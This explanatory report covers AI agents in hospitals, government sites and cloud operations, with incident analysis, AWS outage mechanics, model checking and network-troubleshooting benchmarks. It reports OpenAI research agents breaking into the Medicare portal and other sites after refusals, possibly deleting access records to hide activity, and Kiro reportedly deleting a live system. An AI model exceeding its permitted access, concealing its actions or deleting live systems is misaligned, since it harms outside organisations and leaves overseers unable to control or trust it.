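The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. It has no authority over administrative software or certain tools that support clinicians' decisions, so some hospital agents fall outside its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. To change the device later, a manufacturer generally has to make another submission.

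A 2022 law lets manufacturers avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

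The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make, according to the National Law Review. A self-revising agent could therefore, in principle, have such a plan. Nobody can list in advance the prompts that Pythia will write, but a manufacturer could specify a test that each new prompt must pass before it is used. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept this as an adequate description of the changes.

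Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans. There is also little precedent for language models. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from the company UpDoc, cleared by the agency in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and decisions follow a fixed protocol.

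In a discussion paper in August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is considering how to handle changes by the manufacturer, gradual evolution of the model and updates by an outside supplier. Its options range from having the manufacturer document a change internally to requiring FDA authorisation first. The discussion paper does not alter current policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

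The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to changes in supplier updates. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, advises them to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model. It has also suggested rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would work well for changes that affect many cases, but a test with only six brain-fog notes would give a poor estimate of how much had changed.

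The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before launch measures only one version, while monitoring can follow the device as it changes. Existing quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when its design changes, but Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may drift without a distinct change that would trigger a new check. Lenz adds that FDA guidance has long allowed the agency to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for later monitoring, but the agency has been reluctant to do so.

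Monitoring suits software that changes, but it exposes patients to each new version before anyone knows how well it works. Whether it catches a failure also depends on which notes clinicians review. If they reviewed only the notes that Pythia flagged for brain fog, they would have none to review when a version stopped flagging any. If they instead read 100 random notes a month, they would find about three with brain fog, so a partial loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for months.

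## Agents nobody had admitted: an Ontario hospital meeting and Australia's Medicare portal

A hospital can retest or monitor an agent only if it knows the agent is there. In 2024, a transcription agent recorded a doctors' meeting at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, that had never approved the agent. In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running in an internal exercise broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both organisations found out afterwards, by email.

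### A former doctor's calendar

On September 23, 2024, physicians at the Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, a discussion of patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. Afterwards it emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and a link to the full transcript.

The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described the breach in a letter to the hospital, available as the AI Incident Database's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The letter relies on the hospital's own report.

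While he worked at the hospital, the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. When he left, the organiser didn't take him off the invitation, so it stayed in his personal calendar for over a year. In September 2024, he installed Otter on his own device. Otter had access to the calendar and used the meeting link to join the rounds. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician himself had not attended the rounds since leaving.

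The doctors discussed seven patients who were in the hospital at the time. The transcript contained their names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment.

The hospital told all 65 recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. Some of the 12 may have left after the meeting, but any who left earlier were still on the list for the same reason as the physician. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, and he did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter itself. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted.

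Not all of the hospital's remedies addressed the failure. It blocked Otter and similar tools on its network, but Otter joined this meeting from outside the network with a working link, so the block would not have kept it out. The hospital also added AI tools to its privacy training, because the training the physician took in 2021 and 2022 had not covered them. The new training can't reach someone who has already left, but it may stop current staff from making the same mistake.

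The commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is to audit whether departing staff lose all their access, including calendar invitations. Another is to require a virtual lobby, where the host admits each participant by hand. The lobby would have given the host a chance to notice Otter before anyone mentioned a patient.

### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI gives its models research questions that are meant to be answered from published statistics. In June 2026, one question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for what its model did. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the statement, reports that the model was an experimental one for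 internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages the government released to parliament. Between about 4 and 5 am on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes national health statistics. When that failed, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal researchers use for aggregate figures.

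The agent apparently began with ordinary requests for statistics. When the portal refused some of them, the agent found a weakness in the public website that let it reach non-public parts of the site without an account. There it ran commands, read source code and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the figure on skin medicines.

The table adds dates from Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*.

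| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI starts to review earlier runs |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare intrusion |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security problems |
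| September 11, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre |
| September 17 | The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, learns of the intrusion |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The government therefore heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 of them and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

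### Conflicting accounts of the intrusion

OpenAI and the government agree there is no sign that the agent reached any individual's medical records. The portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle claims, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

OpenAI also changed its account of whether the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of this, but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Credentials from a harmless statistics portal might open something more sensitive. Before OpenAI published the revised account, Albanese had said that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, as Cyprus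 Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles gave the first official description of the agents' contact with three other Australian bodies, calling it "entirely normal", which also looks too generous. According to OpenAI's later statement, agents tried and failed to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. They also found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health, although OpenAI says it is unclear whether that information was meant to be open. An agent also obtained internal logs and settings through the public mapping tool of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

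The most serious dispute is whether OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, studied how the agents collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. It reported that they set up temporary email inboxes and private accounts on a service that scans websites for malware, downloaded data through the service, and then deleted the access records or made them unreachable.

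A co-founder of the firm said it was "possible" that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks. But the firm couldn't establish whether they did so on purpose or because of the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. Those limits could plausibly explain the use of the scanning service, since an agent that can't open a page directly might use any service that returns its contents. They are a less convincing explanation for the deleted records, because deleting records would not help an agent answer a research question. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved routine research tasks.

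These findings don't show that the agent hid anything at the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that there was no evidence that the model had deleted data or given itself a way to return. The agent's trajectory would be better evidence than the traces it left on websites, because it might show whether the agent reasoned about being seen. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence", but the public has only the company's summary.

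### What changed in Australia and at OpenAI

OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gives its models there stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff for urgent review. It paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025.

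Stored pages protect outside websites during training because the agent has no live server to attack, but they do not by themselves make the agent more likely to stop when a website refuses a request. This will matter again if a later version of the model works for customers on the live internet.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation, which would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. It sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Gallagher asked for the data on the ageing portal to be moved to the government's better-protected open data platform. The incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

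### A stale invitation and an ignored refusal

A thorough test of Otter would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The tool joined a meeting in its user's calendar, transcribed it and sent the participants a summary, as its makers intended. The fault was that the meeting invitation remained active after the doctor who held it had stopped attending. Nobody had needed to think about the invitation while he stayed away, but it became dangerous when he connected software that joined meetings automatically.

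The agent at the Medicare portal had never been given permission, and it treated a refusal as an obstacle to its task. A person looking up spending on skin medicines would normally stop when refused, or email the agency. One possible explanation is that training rewarded correct answers without penalising how the agent got them, in which case an answer obtained by breaking in would score as well as one taken from a published table. OpenAI's statement describes what the agent did but not what in the training led to it.

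OpenAI's agents had behaved this way more than three weeks before the Medicare intrusion. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that on May 25 and 26 an OpenAI agent tried to get photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre from a University of New Mexico digital library. When it couldn't get them, it searched the library's website for weaknesses. It failed to break in and then flooded the server with requests, according to Engadget. On May 28, another agent probed the statistics site Data USA after a query failed. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to look back.

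None of the tasks in the incidents Transluce examined involved cybersecurity, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. A developer that watched for intrusions only during hacking exercises would have missed these incidents. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October and had taken months to discover or disclose the two it flagged as critical.

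### Why neither side could test the whole system

The chance that a research run ends in a break-in can be written as a product:

P(break-in) = P(refusal) × P(attack | refusal) × P(success | attack)

The first factor is the chance that a website refuses something the agent needs. The second is the chance that the agent then attacks, and the third is the chance that the attack works.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refusal occurs in one run in 10,000, that the agent attacks after one refusal in 100, and that one attack in 10 succeeds. A break-in would then occur in one run in 10 million. A trial of 10,000 ordinary runs would have a 99.9% chance of containing no break-in, while a billion runs would produce about 100. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, so behavior too rare for most tests to reveal could still have occurred many times.

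A developer can measure the second factor much more easily by building mock websites that always refuse. If the attack rate is 1%, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attack. OpenAI would have learned from these runs what kind of failure to expect, but not where it would happen. The third factor depends on the weaknesses of each website the agent might visit. OpenAI couldn't check them all, and testing a stranger's server for weaknesses without permission is the behavior the company wants to prevent.

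Services Australia, by contrast, could not test OpenAI's agent because it did not know the agent existed, and it could not estimate how often such an agent would arrive. But it could look for weaknesses in its own portal. After OpenAI's email, penetration testers, specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, helped confirm this one. The Ontario hospital could likewise have checked its invitation lists against its current staff without having heard of Otter.

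Such checks are useful because they don't depend on knowing which agents are in use. If the survey on unapproved AI tools that Bettelheim reported is even roughly accurate, many hospitals may not know. But the checks cover only access the organisation controls. The Ontario hospital can remove a former doctor from its invitations, but it can't see what software a current doctor has connected to a personal calendar.

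## Two outages at Amazon Web Services in late 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had two outages in late 2025. It ran all the software involved, so it was in a better position than Services Australia, which had no way to test OpenAI's agent. The October outage involved no AI. Conventional automation emptied a DNS record for a database service in Northern Virginia, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. In the December outage, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a live system that customers use to track their spending.

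### How DynamoDB updates its addresses

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses inside many of its other services. Programs look up its address in DNS. AWS groups its data centres into regions, and each region has hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over the servers behind them. The best mix of load balancer addresses changes whenever AWS adds servers or hardware fails, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

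AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers for each of the service's names and the share of traffic each balancer should get. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same job independently in different parts of the region, so the work continues if one fails.

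Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, describes how Enactors apply plans. For each plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of records and then points one top-level record at it. If the plan is bad, an engineer can point that record back at the old set. Before changing a name's records, an Enactor must take a lock, a record that identifies the only Enactor currently allowed to write. The others wait and try again. After finishing a plan, an Enactor runs a clean-up that deletes very old plans so that Route 53 doesn't run out of space for records.

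### An old plan and a clean-up

On the night of October 19, 2025, one Enactor fell far behind because it kept losing the lock to the others and waiting before it tried again. Howard explained the sequence with made-up plan numbers, slightly simplified here:

1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. While this Enactor waits for the lock, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans and the other Enactors apply them.
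3. A second Enactor finishes applying plan 145 and starts the clean-up.
4. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock and applies plan 110 over the newer one. It does not repeat its check.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so much older than plan 145.

The top-level record now pointed to a plan that no longer existed. Any program that looked up DynamoDB's regional name got a valid reply with no addresses. Route 53 reported no error because it had carried out every instruction correctly.

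The Enactors should have repaired the damage when they applied the next plan. But each update also had to save the plan in use as a rollback copy, and the code couldn't handle a missing plan. Route 53 carries out a batch of changes completely or not at all, so every later update failed. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, and many of their tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor.

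The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback copy. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable by protecting it against dangers such as a broken machine or a half-finished update. An engineer who reviewed them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

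### From an empty record to a 14-hour disruption

The table gives the main events from AWS's report, in Pacific time.

| October 19–20, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the software that manages EC2's servers |
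| 5:28 am | EC2 can start new virtual servers again, but many requests still fail |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers start to drop connections |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Engineers spent part of the first 50 minutes finding the right alarm. Hundreds went off for one DynamoDB team alone, and Howard said the alarm that pointed directly at the cause went unnoticed among them for about 15 minutes.

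The DNS record was empty for only 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came afterwards, starting with EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a lease on each physical machine, a record that the machine has recently checked in. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management software tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but customers couldn't start new ones. AWS had no established procedure for this situation.

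Once the leases were back, EC2 had a backlog of network settings to send out. Health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived, marked them as failed and took them out of service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and an automatic safeguard removed working load balancers too. Engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 am.

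In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai call a failure metastable when a system stays broken after the original trigger is gone. EC2's lease problem fits that description. Someone who had predicted the DNS fault exactly, but not its effect on EC2, would have expected an outage about a fifth as long as the real one.

Many other services failed too. People who phoned companies that use Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, got busy tones or silence. Some customers' systems on Redshift, a data-analysis service, were down until the early hours of October 21. A separate defect temporarily prevented Redshift customers worldwide from logging in with one common type of account.

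AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but still locked out legitimate users. Its designers had built it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system continued to respond and returned incorrect results.

### Why ordinary tests miss such faults

The DynamoDB fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which independent processes happen to act. The number of possible orders grows very quickly. If two processes take ten steps each, and each keeps its own steps in sequence, the steps can interleave in

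20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

ways. A third process with ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

Only a few of these orders may be harmful. Suppose the slow process checks its plan in step 1 and applies it in step 2, while the fast process applies a newer plan in step 9 and cleans up in step 10. The record ends up empty only if the slow process checks its plan before the fast process applies the newer one, and applies it after that but before the clean-up. The check can fall in any of 9 places among the fast process's first eight steps, and the clean-up can fall in any of 9 places among the slow process's last eight. So 9 × 9 = 81 orders leave the record empty, or about 1 in 2,300.

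If every order were equally likely, 1,000 test runs would still have about a 65% chance of missing the fault. Real tests usually do worse because, on a lightly loaded test machine, both processes run at a steady pace and the same few orders recur. The harmful orders occur only when one process stalls for a long time between two neighbouring steps.

Howard said a unit test, which checks one small piece of code, might run a million times without producing the sequence behind the real fault. He added that if a test did fail once, an engineer might rerun it, see it pass and blame a temporary glitch.

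The number of new plans also contributed to the outage. Howard said that most of them were for adding capacity or shifting traffic, which could have waited. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor's plan would not have become old enough for the clean-up to delete.

### How a model checker searches the orders

Model checking searches for harmful orders of events without waiting for them to happen. An engineer writes a simplified description of the system, called a model, which defines its starting state and every step each process can take. The engineer also writes an invariant, a rule that must hold in every state, such as "the active plan is never deleted". A program then tries every step from the starting state, every step from each resulting state, and so on. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it prints the steps that led there.

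The program doesn't have to try all 184,756 orders in the example, because many pass through the same states. Each process can be at one of 11 points, before its first step or after one of its ten steps, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. A state also includes facts such as which plan is active, so there are more than 121 states, but their number grows much more slowly than the number of orders.

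*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) models the DynamoDB fault with one Planner and two Enactors, based on AWS's public account. The checker stored 23,201 states and found a failure that needed only four plans. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began to clean up. The slower one then applied plan 3, which the faster one's clean-up then deleted.

With hindsight, Younas knew which components to include and what kind of failure to look for. Still, the rule against deleting the active plan is simple enough that someone could have written it before the outage.

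A later version of the model shows how easily a checker can miss the fault. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, uses ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as a single uninterruptible step, and the checker found no fault. When the blogger split that step into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the fault appeared. Younas had repaired his own model by making the dangerous steps uninterruptible, so the checker was right to find no fault in ChatGPT's translation, which described something close to the repaired system.

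What a check can find also depends on the size of the model. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) notes that a check covers only the configuration the engineer gives it, and takes little computation only when that configuration is small, such as three machines. If Younas had limited the Planner to two plans, no plan might ever have become old enough to delete. In Brooker's *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (2026), checking a small locking program with only two clients and three writes required exploring 10,198,126 states.

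The hardest requirement is that the model match the running software. AWS had formal models for other parts of DynamoDB but none for this one. When engineers built one in TLA+ after the outage, Howard said, they found that the original design was correct. The code had gradually diverged from it in small details, and those changes had introduced the race. A model check at the design stage would therefore have passed, but, as with Pythia, the result would have described an earlier version.

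The engineers then had Amazon Q, an AI assistant, compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The team had a checked fix by October 22 and installed it in every region by October 28. Meanwhile, AWS had switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. This was safe because DNS records stay as they are when nobody updates them.

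AI is also reducing the effort this kind of checking takes. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that AWS combined language models with mathematical reasoning tools and found more than 800 bugs in 22 widely used open-source projects. That count doesn't show how many bugs remain. The bugs tended to be in error-handling code, which runs less often than other code. The DynamoDB fault fits this pattern, because it arose from retries, clean-up and rollback. AWS now applies the method to DynamoDB too and is offering it to selected customers.

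A mathematical proof can go further than a model check by covering systems of every size. Until recently few engineers attempted one, because proofs took so much expertise. According to Metadata, AI agents can now prove several classic protocols correct, and the best model proved 31 of the 70 hardest targets in a new benchmark. For his locking program, Brooker used a tool that translates the running code into a form suitable for proof, which makes the version being proved less likely to differ from the code. The project took about three hours of his time and a day of work by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

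None of this would have predicted the EC2 collapse, which was caused by the amount of work in the queue, not by a forbidden state. Brooker and Desai write that AWS increasingly simulates load and timing to study such problems. After the outage, AWS said it would build tests for the recovery of EC2's leases.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Kiro can change running systems as well as write code. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up on which an application runs. The outage lasted 13 hours.

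Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China. Core services such as computing and storage kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give a duration. It also didn't mention whether Kiro deleted anything, so the account of the agent's decision still depends on anonymous employees.

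The newspaper also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that this incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Too little information is public to say how the tool failed.

### Excessive permissions and a bad decision

In a cloud system, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. According to the press account, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally required it.

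If the misconfigured role was the cause, AWS could have foreseen the danger without knowing anything about Kiro. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS could have listed every role able to delete the live Cost Explorer system and checked whether each one needed that permission. Such an audit shows the worst that could happen, but not whether or when it will.

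If the agent's decision was the cause, AWS also needed to know how often Kiro deletes a system when it can. Checking permissions would not have shown this, but engineers could have measured it by giving Kiro the same fault many times in a copy of the system or on a digital twin of the live one.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system, but a person and an agent may not be equally likely to do so. Suppose that 1,000 changes a year are made under the same overly broad roles. If engineers make them and wrongly delete a live system in one change in 100,000, AWS should expect one such deletion a century. If an agent makes them and does so in one change in 1,000, AWS should expect one a year.

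Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has published no error rates for engineers or agents, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The two explanations are compatible, because either a narrower role or a better decision by the agent would have prevented the outage. If the press account is accurate, Amazon went too far in saying the cause was "not AI". But to blame only Kiro in a headline is to leave out the people who gave it the power to delete a live system.

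It is also unclear why Kiro's own safeguard did not prevent the deletion. According to the AWS statement in The Decoder, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes that setting. Either someone had turned the requests off, so nobody reviewed the deletion, or someone approved it, much as reviewers let through many of the planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

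### Safeguards after the December outage

AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access (access to systems that customers use). Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that AWS also gave staff more training in using AI tools. It is unclear from the public statements whether the second person reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. Someone who reviews only an agent's access can't know which commands it will later choose.

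Security engineers usually recommend least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Unlike peer review, it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. It is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own steps and nobody has a full list of the permissions it will need. Deleting and recreating a system is also a sensible repair when engineers use that system only for testing. A practical compromise is to let the agent delete test systems freely but require it to request permission before deleting anything customers use.

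The argument over causes continued into the following spring. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation again concerns permissions and limits, and it would also apply to an agent's error.

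### Deleting something that is still in use

In both outages, if the press account of Kiro is right, software deleted something that customers were using. Narrower permissions would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because the clean-up process needed permission to delete plans and normally used it correctly. The failure came from how that process interacted with other components, most of which also worked as intended. In the Cost Explorer outage, one agent had more permissions than its task needed. That outage required no unusual timing, so a search through the possible orders of events would have added little.

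A rule against deleting anything in active use could have blocked both deletions, whatever caused them. For DynamoDB, the check for active use and the deletion would have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise the check could be out of date by the time of the deletion. The slow Enactor applied its old plan because an earlier check had gone out of date in this way. Route 53's all-or-nothing updates could probably provide such an operation, since the Enactors already use them to confirm that they still hold the lock.

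Model checking and limited permissions are also more useful together when agents are involved. A model checker needs a list of the steps that each process can take. The Enactor has a short, fixed list, but an agent such as Kiro decides its steps as it goes. Several agents working on the same system make the problem worse. An engineer can get around this by assuming that an agent may take any action its role permits, at any time. The check then fails if the role lets the agent delete the live system. When the role allows only a few harmless actions, the checker may be able to cover every order in which the agent could take them, without anyone having to predict what the agent will decide.

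## Agents that diagnose and repair networks, in emulators and in live operation

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do to a network but don't make it better at repairs. Researchers test agents' repair skills on emulated networks, which are software copies where they can create faults without affecting users. In tests published between 2025 and August 2026, the better agents usually noticed that something was wrong but often missed the cause, and some of their repairs broke connections that had been working. An engineer at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, reports that agents on a live network resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without help.

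### How an emulated test works

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the NIKA benchmark. NIKA uses Kathará, an emulator that runs each router, switch and computer as a separate container (an isolated package of software) and links them with virtual cables. The containers run real networking software, so traffic flows and fails much as it would on physical machines.

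Most tests of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The emulator starts a healthy network.
2. A program creates a fault, for example by shutting down one router's connection.
3. The agent receives its task, in some benchmarks as a ticket like those that users send to a helpdesk.
4. The agent probes the network. It might use ping, which sends a small message to a machine and waits for a reply, or read a router's settings and error counters.
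5. The agent submits a diagnosis. In some benchmarks it also changes the configuration.
6. A grader compares the result with the fault that the program created.

NIKA covers 54 kinds of issue, including broken links, wrong settings, overloaded devices and attacks. Combining these issues with five network scenarios of various sizes gives 640 incidents. An agent has to decide whether anything is wrong, which device and component are responsible, and why. Wang and colleagues ran three OpenAI models twice each on 150 incidents.

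| Model | Detected a problem | Located it | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems with overloaded resources. When the symptoms were indirect, it tended to give a vague diagnosis such as "link unstable", even when error counters indicated a more specific fault. As the networks grew from an average of 11 devices to 101, agents detected problems about as often but became worse at locating and explaining them.

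Every NIKA scenario contains a fault, so GPT-5's 89% detection rate measures how often it noticed a fault, but not how often it would report one on a healthy network.

Newer models still have trouble finding root causes. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 126 diagnosis tasks based on real maintenance cases. The agent types commands, and the benchmark replays what the actual equipment returned. The devices come from several manufacturers, and in some tasks the most direct diagnostic command doesn't work. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, found the full root cause in 47.6% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, did so in 34.9%, and agents using Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 25.4% and 17.5%.

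Experts had also listed the commands needed to justify each diagnosis. Codex ran 51.6% of them and Claude Code 26.8%. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents often give correct answers without the evidence an operator would require. An engineer who has to approve a repair can't check a diagnosis without that evidence. But an agent gets credit only for running the exact command on the right device, so a low score doesn't prove that it guessed.

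### Tickets that report a fault on a healthy network

Helpdesk tickets are often wrong, and *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, August 2026) tests how agents respond to them. The benchmark has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. In 80 of them, the ticket accurately describes a real fault. In 72 false-premise scenarios, the ticket reports a fault on a healthy network. In another 24, the ticket blames the wrong device for a real fault, and in the last 24 it gives the wrong cause.

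Three agents each attempted every scenario three times, with the same 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. SADE, which came from the research group that ran the tests, and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but SADE also had written playbooks for different families of fault. The third agent, ReAct, used GPT-5 and alternates between reasoning and acting.

A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1. A correct diagnosis counted for 70% of the score and the quality of the explanation for 30%. The averages exclude runs in which the agent used up its turns without answering.

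| Ticket | Scenarios | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| False premise | 72 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |
| Wrong device | 24 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Wrong cause | 24 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |

A ticket that blamed the wrong device or cause made little difference, because a real fault leaves evidence. An agent that investigates a healthy switch finds nothing wrong, keeps looking and eventually reaches the failed router. This persistence becomes a weakness on a healthy network, where there is no fault to find.

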